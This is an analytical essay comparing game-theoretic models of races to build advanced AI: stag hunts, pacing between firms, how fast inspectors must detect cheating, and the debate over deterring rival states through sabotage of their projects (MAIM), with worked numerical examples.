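Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar threshold at RAND, a policy research organization. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first country to finish gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country at the baseline pace that faces an accelerating rival finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

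(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger than the left side. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, for example, the change comes at c = 2.4.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. In its model, two players decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment goes wrong with probability q, in which case both lose D. Leaving aside the cost of deployment and any share of the prize for the second player, the player that deploys first expects (1 − q)V − qD and the other expects −qD. The difference is (1 − q)V, which doesn't depend on D.

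With V = 1, D = 9 and q = 20%, deploying first is worth −1.0 and letting the rival do so is worth −1.8. If D is 90 instead, the values are −17.2 and −18. Deploying first is still better by 0.8, although the expected loss is much larger. Tan calls the set of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the suicide region. A larger D widens this region because more of the players' deployments carry an expected loss, but it doesn't make players deploy more often.

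Under these simplifying assumptions, the suicide region begins where q exceeds V/(V + D). This is the essay's condition for a stag hunt, with V in place of W. The essay calls an agreement feasible at the same values for which Tan calls the race suicidal.

The two calculations are compatible because they compare racing with different alternatives. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. A player who expects its rival to build anyway makes a similar comparison, between P and S. Both contain −qD, so the catastrophe cancels out. But a player whose rival would pause compares T with R, and only T contains −qD, so the catastrophe counts fully against racing. Tan more or less acknowledges this when he contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues. He writes that theirs describes the choice before a race begins, while in his the race is under way and the opponent's acceleration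 is the default.

Tan's result explains why a race is hard to stop once each side is sure the other will deploy. It does not support his claim that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a stag hunt, an agreement can work by changing what each side expects of the other. Tan himself allows that the leader could put safety first if monitoring showed that a rival was far from deployment, though he predicts a sprint once the rival gets close.

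In the essay's model, a limited disaster that made people take the danger more seriously could raise D or q and so turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Tan's, a higher D changes nothing unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. He suggests making the deployer alone liable for deploying an unsafe system, since a cost that only one side pays does not cancel out. The liability would have to reach 2D to make the deployer as cautious as someone who counted both sides' losses, and Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much. He also suggests sharing the prize, since nobody would gain by being first if the second player received half.

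### Does staying out make anyone safer?

The catastrophe cancels out only if one player's restraint does not reduce the danger from the other. Both Tan and the essay assume that it doesn't. In the essay's model, the risk is q whether one side builds or both do, because the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one.

Suppose instead that the loser's system is just as likely to escape control and that nobody can stop it. If the two systems fail independently, joining a race raises the risk of disaster from q to q + q(1 − q). Joining therefore adds q(1 − q)D in expected damage, while the expected loss from staying out is (1 − q)W. Staying out is better, even if the rival will race regardless, when q > W/D, which is about 11% in the running example. Above that level, staying out is the dominant strategy, so neither side has to trust the other. This assumption about the loser's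 system is as extreme as the essay's, and the truth is probably somewhere between them.

The risk may also depend on whether there is a race, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams drop precautions to win. If a lone builder runs a risk of 5% and two racing builders run a risk of 20%, the essay's payoffs become T = 0.5, R = 0, S = −1.4 and P = −1.8. This is a game of chicken, so a side that is certain its rival will build does better to stay out.

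*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down, though it can still win. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage (a, from 0 to 1), the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence (C, where a safe win is worth 1) and technological uncertainty (σ). More uncertainty makes the more capable or faster state less likely to win.

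For two equally capable states, let B = 0.15/σ. A mutual pause is an equilibrium if

C ≥ a[1 − exp(−B)]/0.3 − 1,

and pausing is best even against a racing rival if

C ≥ 0.85a[exp(B) − 1]/0.3 − 1.

Below the first threshold, both players race. Between the first and second thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. Above the second, both players pause without needing to trust each other.

| Winner's advantage a | Uncertainty σ | Mutual pause possible above | Pausing dominant above |
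|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

Pausing can be dominant because it lowers the risk. In the first row, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time, and its wins are always safe. Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, as luck does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

A gap in capability can lead one state to race while the other pauses. If one state has a lead of 0.2 in the first row's scenario, it wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. Both states race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States build a secure lead and then offer China a share of the benefits in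 return for accepting safety rules. He assumes that a rival certain to lose would take the deal. In this model, a laggard that still has some chance of winning might prefer to race, unless the lead is very large or the share is generous enough to reduce the winner's advantage.

A pause is much more attractive in this model than in the essay, because the essay's players give up the prize by not building, whereas these states continue toward superintelligence with perfect safety. A real moratorium might end with the problem of control only half solved. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 on. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government's C is nearer to 1 or to 9.

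### Whose payoffs, and whose estimate of the risk?

These models give each country or company a single W, but the people in it value winning differently. The researcher Katja Grace made this objection in a 2023 essay for Time. Most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, she wrote, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. In the essay's formula, with D = 9, somebody for whom winning is worth 0.1 faces a stag hunt once the risk exceeds about 1%, while a founder for whom it is worth 3 does so only above 25%. Grace warned that talk of an arms race strengthens the idea that these few need to pursue their interests, and she argued that everyone else should be wary of letting them decide.

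She also objected that real people can change the game by talking, making commitments, checking that others keep them, and lobbying governments for rules. Grace's essay compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice rather than an arms race. Everyone could reach riches on the far shore by stepping carefully. This comparison is close to a stag hunt, though it does little to explain how people on the ice could be sure that nobody will run. An advocate of racing could reply that it fits rival American companies better than rival governments, whose citizens may care very much who wins.

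A player might race because it trusts itself more than its rival to keep control of advanced AI. Tan models this as a "saviour premium". If a player believes that its own risk of losing control is lower than its rival's, the catastrophe no longer cancels out when it compares deploying first with letting the rival do so. Deploying first then gains extra value equal to D, the size of the catastrophe, times the difference in risk. With D = 9, risks of 10% for the player and 20% for the rival add 0.9. The worse the feared catastrophe, the stronger this reason to race. In the essay's model, a player that puts both risks at 15% needs to be 63% sure that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. If it puts the rival's risk at 30%, it needs to be 74% sure.

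The players may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is for whoever builds it. Abraham and colleagues assume a shared assessment, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves differing beliefs to future work, but the essay's payoffs show how such differences can matter. Suppose that A puts q at 5% and B puts it at 20%, with W = 1 and D = 9 for both. A faces a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever B does. B would pause if A did, but if B knows A's view, it expects A to race and therefore races too. By their own estimates, A gets −0.45 and B gets −1.80, although each would get 0 if both paused. A mutual pause can be an equilibrium only if A's estimate rises above 10%, so making B more worried would not help.

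Even if both sides put the risk at 20%, they will race if each is convinced that the other puts it at 5%. Announcing their estimates does not solve this, because a player that believed 5% would also have reason to announce 20%. If the rival believed the announcement and paused, that player could race alone and get 0.50 instead of −0.45.

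## When rivals can keep to a slower pace

A developer that pauses can start again as soon as it notices its rival racing, so it can try going slowly without committing itself to losing. The matrices leave this out because they give each player a single move. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

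### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for three years and then pauses for one gains 3. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, for example, the probability of disaster within a year is just under 10%. The hazard can rise with the more capable firm's distance above the threshold, but the weaker firm adds nothing to it.

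A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), so its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is greater than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

In Fudenberg and Koh's racing profile, both firms always race. In the pacing profile, tied firms race until they reach the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they start above it, they pause until it catches up, unless the wait would be so long that they prefer to race. A firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader chooses its best response to the follower's racing, which may be to wait.

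### What pacing is worth to the pair

Suppose that the hazard is λ everywhere above the threshold and that the firms are tied exactly on it. If they pace forever, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without danger. Per unit of current profit, this is worth

1/[r − g(α − β)].

If they race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future in the same way as a higher discount rate. Racing is worth

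1/[r + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the growth the firms give up by moving at speed g instead of 1. This threshold does not depend on the discount rate. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, it is a hazard of 0.1 per unit of time, say a year.

This compares two futures for the pair of firms. Each firm controls only its own speed, so establishing the conditions for an equilibrium requires a separate argument.

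### What each firm will do

In this model, if one firm starts racing, its rival sees this at once and races too. The first firm gains no lead and gets the value of mutual racing, so it has no reason to race if pacing is worth more. If mutual racing is worth more, a firm can secure at least that value by racing, whatever its rival does, so pacing breaks down. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium exactly when it is better for both firms than mutual racing.

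Racing is an equilibrium under a different condition. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but gains from the other's restraint, so the net cost to each is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone bears the full cost, (1 − g)α. It also gets no safety unless it is ahead, because a racing rival that is level with it will cross the threshold anyway. If its rival always races, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down only if λ is above (1 − g)α, so racing is also an equilibrium up to that point.

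With the invented values α = 0.5, β = 0.3, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.25.

| Hazard λ | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Profiles that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

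In the middle region, the firms are in much the same position as players in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a rising hazard, in which a firm on the threshold has a small lead. The leader doesn't know which kind of rival it faces when it decides whether to slow down. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down to let the rival catch up and then racing is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately.

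When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer mutual racing, so their game is a deadlock. There is no level of hazard at which tied firms on the threshold would both rather pace but cannot. The prisoner's dilemma has disappeared because neither firm can get ahead before the other responds.

That benefits the firms, but not necessarily anyone else. The firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and at a hazard of 0.05 they race even though disaster is more likely than not within 14 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the losses to society. Cooperation between the firms need not be safe either. At a hazard of 0.15, the example meets the conditions for another equilibrium, in which the firms take turns developing dangerously and both earn more than they would by pacing.

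Pacing can also come too late. At the same hazard, tied firms more than about 0.5 above the threshold prefer racing forever to waiting about a year for safety to catch up. Faster safety research helps because the firms give up less growth by keeping to its pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

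Developers have internal AI models that are more capable than the ones they sell. In an extension of the game-theoretic model, a firm deploys each capability after a lag L, and its rival can see the capability only then. Profits and danger also begin at deployment. Each firm paces as long as what it sees of its rival is consistent with pacing, and otherwise races. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and keeps that lead afterwards.

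With the example's values and a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 5 and secret racing is worth 10 − 6exp(−0.1L), where L is the lag in years. Secret racing is therefore worth 4 with no lag and about 5.1 with a lag of two years, so at two years pacing collapses, although both firms would be better off if it held. The longest lag at which pacing can hold is about 0.7 years at a hazard of 0.12, 1.8 years at 0.15 and 4.6 years at 0.20. At 0.25 and above, pacing can hold at any lag, because racing would be worth no more than pacing even against a rival that never reacted. Below 0.25, a long enough lag makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

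Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Tests of released models would not be enough, since the advantage comes from what happens before release. The findings would also have to reach the rival in some form, because the rival's response deters cheating.

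Even then, both firms would have to know where the safety threshold is, as they do in the model. Two real companies could disagree about how far safety research has come, and the more optimistic one would seem to the other to be cheating.

Besides catching companies that speed up, an inspector may have to prove that a company has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops developing can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the rival tends to learn too late, a company that stops will fall behind while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster.

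However, faster detection can also discourage a firm from stopping first, because each would rather stop second and loses little by waiting if detection is quick. If each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever happens, then at intermediate levels of trust, speeding up detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Speeding it up further can restore that equilibrium. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

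### How fast an inspector must be

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how detection affects the incentive to cheat, with two countries instead of two firms. In the notation of the matrices, its payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6, a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its program and both get 1.0. A country that cheats and is caught with probability p therefore expects 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no better than the 2.5 from mutual restraint once p reaches 32%. Monitoring this good turns the game into a stag hunt, because mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium and mutual racing remains one. But at that threshold cheating would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government that feared the consequences might insist on a much higher chance of detection.

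Inspectors need to detect a secret program before it overtakes the country that is still pausing. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. A program started one year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after two years would need 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

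Faster detection costs more, and in the example, after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, there could be no agreement. Gan has no evidence for the payoffs behind these figures, so the figures are only illustrations. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable because it mainly requires that computing power keeps growing while the capability gap stays the same.

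### Three reasons to hurry

How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on what a party would gain by cheating. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan breaks this gain into parts for commercial labs. One more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard over the whole period of dangerous development, and Gan calculates how large this reduction must be for a lab to accept the extra month.

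Under a common rule for all N labs, the reduction only has to make up for receiving the profits a month later, which costs the discount rate, r. A lab that decides for itself counts only 1/N of the hazard it adds, so it requires N times as large a reduction. Gan calls this effect the hazard externality. Delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, which adds κ(N − 1)π, where κ measures how much timing matters in the contest and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the full requirement is

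Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Racing labs therefore reject some delays that the common rule would accept even if those delays reduced the hazard by only 1/33 as much.

Gan takes the number of labs, the length of the race and its probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes a discount rate of 3% a year and a prize share of one half, then fits κ to the research spending he assumes for racing labs. With that value of κ, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If the race at full speed took less than about 13 months, or its probability of catastrophe were below about 12%, no value of κ would produce the assumed behavior.

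| | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing either motive nearly stops the race because each multiplies the effect of the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates weighs any gain from speed, including winning the prize, against only a third of that hazard, so the gain looks three times as large by comparison. The contest's share of the blame therefore depends heavily on which motive Gan removes first.

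The common rule is close to a complete halt, which may be more than any government or industry would accept. If it could delay the end of the race by at most a year, it could lower the probability of catastrophe to 47% at best. Restraint by one lab lowers the risk less. If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace alone, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

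Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 54%. With the same share for safety, a common rule on speed would lower the risk to about 4%.

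He expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail as well, because each lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs in his argument cannot respond to each other, as in a game played only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, rivals respond immediately to a breach they can see, which can eliminate the gain. The Accord's auditors might therefore help labs keep to a slower pace if rivals learned what the auditors found about internal capabilities. Gan notes that the Accord does not require companies to publish the results.

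### Who profits from a slower pace

Some critics think the leading AI companies want a slowdown because it would keep them in the lead. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates and, by his estimate, is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger and hurt smaller firms*, 2026) that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the most computing power and capital. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request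 for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only large companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent, pointing out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The evaluators' independence also matters for the game-theory models, which assume that inspectors report truthfully.

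Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep to a slower pace only when it is profitable, so a company's profit from a slowdown does not show that it invented the danger. But their model cannot rule out that a slowdown is a cartel, because it excludes the usual reasons for one by assuming that development is free and that α is greater than β. Under these assumptions, both firms always earn more by advancing together if there is no hazard. If β were greater, because competition passed most of the benefits of progress to customers, tied firms would profit from not advancing even if AI were perfectly safe. If development cost money, a joint slowdown would also save them that expense. Gan thinks the law could distinguish rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but his model has no prices or customers, and he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

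Defenders of pacing have a better answer to Bellamy, which is that only the leader holds back in the pacing profile. A freeze on every company would preserve his six-month gap, but under pacing the follower races until it catches up. This adds no danger because the hazard depends on the most capable system. A limit that applied only at the frontier would let smaller companies close the gap.

The leader has to be willing to wait for followers to catch up. In the running example with a hazard of 0.15, a leader on the threshold waits only if its lead is below about 0.9, which the follower could close in 1.8 years. With a larger lead, it prefers to race on. The version of pacing that is fairest to followers is therefore the one a dominant company has most reason to refuse. In an essay passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei favors regulating all US frontier companies because regulation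 would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. Such regulation would remove the need for the leader's consent, though whether smaller companies could afford to comply would depend on how the rules were written.

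## States, sabotage and deterrence

A company that falls behind its rivals can speed up or lobby for a slowdown, but it has no military. A state that expects to lose a race to superintelligence can also attack the leader's project, and the leader has to allow for this before it decides to race.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states have historically resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, and this can happen even if neither side wants a war. As an invented example, suppose two states each hold half of something worth 10. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, but each would lose 2 from the fighting. Peace is therefore worth 5 to each side and war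 is worth 3. But if one state is about to build superintelligence and the other expects to be left with 1, the other does better to fight now. Both would prefer a deal that left the second state with 4, but nothing would force the first to keep its promise once it had superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

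### Threatening a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a deterrence regime based on this temptation to attack. It called the regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy.

A state must first detect that a rival is approaching superintelligence, early enough to act. It then threatens to sabotage the project if the rival crosses some line, which both sides must roughly understand. If the rival carries on, the state escalates from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to strikes on data centers. This requires the project to be vulnerable and the state to be willing to risk retaliation. Deterrence works if the rival expects all this and therefore decides not to push ahead.

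A small game tree shows when that happens. Sabotage stops the project with probability b and leads to a war with probability w, whether or not it stops the project. A war reduces each side's payoff by K. If the project is undisturbed, the leader expects to gain G and its rival expects to lose L.

```
Leader
 |-- holds back:     leader 0, rival 0
 |-- pushes ahead
      Rival
       |-- accepts:    leader G, rival -L
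       |-- sabotages:  leader (1 - b)G - wK, rival -(1 - b)L - wK
```

The way to solve a tree like this is to start with the last decision. The threat is credible, meaning that the rival would really carry it out, if

bL > wK.

A leader that expects sabotage holds back if

wK > (1 − b)G.

The risk of war therefore has to be high enough to deter the leader but low enough that the rival would still carry out the attack. In the earlier example, where winning is worth 1 and a loss of control costs 9, a 5% chance of losing control gives G = 0.5. The rival's expected loss, L, is 5.2 if defeat costs it 5, and 1.4 if defeat costs it 1. If a war costs each side 9, the limits are as follows.

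| Chance that sabotage works | Cost of defeat | Leader deterred if risk of war is above | Threat credible if risk of war is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1% | 46% |
| 80% | 1 | 1% | 12% |
| 20% | 5 | 4% | 12% |
| 20% | 1 | 4% | 3% |

In the last row, no level of risk meets both conditions, so deterrence fails. MAIM works best if defeat would be terrible and projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe both are true, and most of their critics doubt at least one.

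### Seeing the project in time

Frontier AI projects are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that these projects need data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most labs have lax security. But the capabilities of the AI systems are harder to judge than the data centers are to find. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, can't easily be counted, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.

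In the tree, the rival always sees the project. If the rival detects it only some of the time, the leader may risk going ahead. In the first row's example with a 10% risk of war, the leader is deterred only if the chance of detection is above 38%. If the risk of war is 2%, that chance has to be above 86%.

Jason Ross Arnold worries that poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability could catch states off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report both objections, accept that these dangers are real but attribute them to the development of advanced AI rather than to MAIM, whose recommendations include transparency and inspections to reduce them. They seem right about the source of the dangers, but a state that has publicly threatened to attack over a particular development may act faster on a false report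 of it than a state that has made no threat.

Detection also has to be fast. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AI systems improving themselves might go from the red line to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, and that if the change turns out to be faster, inspections would let states agree on an earlier line.

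Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without large data centers. Deterrence could then slow AI development but not stop it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja claim little more than this, since they hope that MAIM will hold for "some years" while states build a more verifiable system. Neither side estimates how long it would hold.

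### Agreeing on a red line

Several critics say that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja offer one, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own. They concede that a vaguer threshold such as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations.

A recursion is more definite than AGI, but a developer could approach it gradually. Rendall and colleagues say AI engineering's reliance on AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of it. If people do a little less of the research each month, it is hard to say when a rival should attack.

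Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. US generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threat. Ambiguity may work less well for AI research, because a lab that automates another part of its work may see this as routine, whereas a country that takes down a power grid knows it has done something hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja would handle this through continuous talks between states and, if talks failed, through mild early sabotage to signal that the rival had gone too far.

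A threat works only on a government that takes it seriously. Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and Abecassis doubt that states will have the foresight to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks, even when the stakes are low. That is good evidence that states will have the means to attack, but weaker evidence that a president would authorize an attack over a technology that Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss as science fiction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the problem circular, because MAIM works only if important decision-makers already believe in it.

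### Climbing the ladder

MAIM's supporters want to keep sabotage limited, because the more a state can do with covert operations and cyberattacks, the less it needs missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether these milder methods will keep working. Few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces, and a well-funded AI project could use many AI systems to find and fix its own weaknesses. If covert operations and cyberattacks stopped working, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. A state that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system in a certain data center might fire missiles at the center and start a nuclear crisis.

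Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project would take significant time and effort, which a racing developer can't easily spare, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also want states to avoid defenses that others could see as a drastic escalation. They say a state that hardened its project anyway, refused inspections and ignored milder sabotage would show its belligerent intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". They don't specify these steps, but if cyberattacks had stopped working, the obvious ones would be strikes, which their critics fear.

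Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage in response to it is self-defense. Their argument works only if the rival is really seeking dominance. The leader in the tree could be a company that wants to sell better software, and another state might be unable to tell that from a bid for dominance.

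Whether the United States or China would ever take the last step is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in another country. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the two countries already dispute its status, so a race could also start a war there.

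### Whether losing a project is enough to deter

Rehman and colleagues also object that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the program either way. Abecassis similarly thinks that an attack would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it. The tree supports them. If there is no risk of war, a leader facing sabotage that works 80% of the time still expects to gain 0.1 by pushing ahead, compared with 0 for holding back. It might as well try, unless it has to spend a good deal of new money that it would lose if sabotage succeeded.

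Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state it does not deter, because that state would have to spend resources on defense and might choose less threatening research methods. They also expect that in practice a state would stop racing if it anticipated the full range of responses.

The same calculation bears on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and knowledge of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD is the wrong standard, because MAIM threatens to stop a project in advance, as the US tried to do with Iran's nuclear program, and an anonymous attack can do that too. They are right that anonymous sabotage can work, but it is also less likely to start a war. In the game tree, that makes the threat more credible but gives the leader less to fear, so anonymous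 sabotage may delay projects without discouraging anyone from starting them. Iran is also a weak precedent because it had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether states should try deterrence. They say they can't determine whether deterrence or an AI race is more likely to end in nuclear escalation.

### What a country gets by racing alone

The threat of attack also affects whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because it lowers the payoff from racing alone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant advocates of racing their two main assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned mainly with survival.

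On these assumptions, a rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its own existence and might risk a limited attack, hoping the war would stay limited. The leader can avoid this only if the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence means, if the project stays secret, or if the rival thinks it can win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the assumption that states are informed. Secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale, and a rival that expects to win has to be close enough that the leader might lose.

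A state that avoids war still has to keep control of its system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control, but a system that could defeat any superpower's military would also threaten the country that built it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give its operators enormous power at home, and they think a liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive this. If a country had an 80% chance of getting past each of these three dangers, its chance of getting past all three would be only about 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

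The third danger, a concentration of power, is a doubtful reason for a government to hold back. Citizens would lose from it, but the leaders who decided to race might be the ones who gained the power. The proposed solution, an agreement with inspections, also assumes that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That might be true of a secret military program, but it is harder to believe when most frontier companies plan to have AI systems automate AI research, as Hendrycks and Khoja report.

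Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the disputed payoffs in a series of matrices. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, then change one payoff at a time.

| | Both pause (R) | Races alone (T) | Both race (P) | Pauses alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
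| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers include war, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, and good technical control of AI would not remove all of them. Lowering P makes a race worse, but it remains a prisoner's dilemma.

T, the payoff from racing while the rival pauses, falls because the winner may get less than it hopes for. Perhaps no single advance in AI would let a country dominate others, so it would need to be many steps ahead. Such a lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal models, train their own on the leader's outputs or sabotage the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a security scale where level 5 means being able to stop the best-resourced states. With this lower T, a country does equally well by racing or pausing if its rival pauses.

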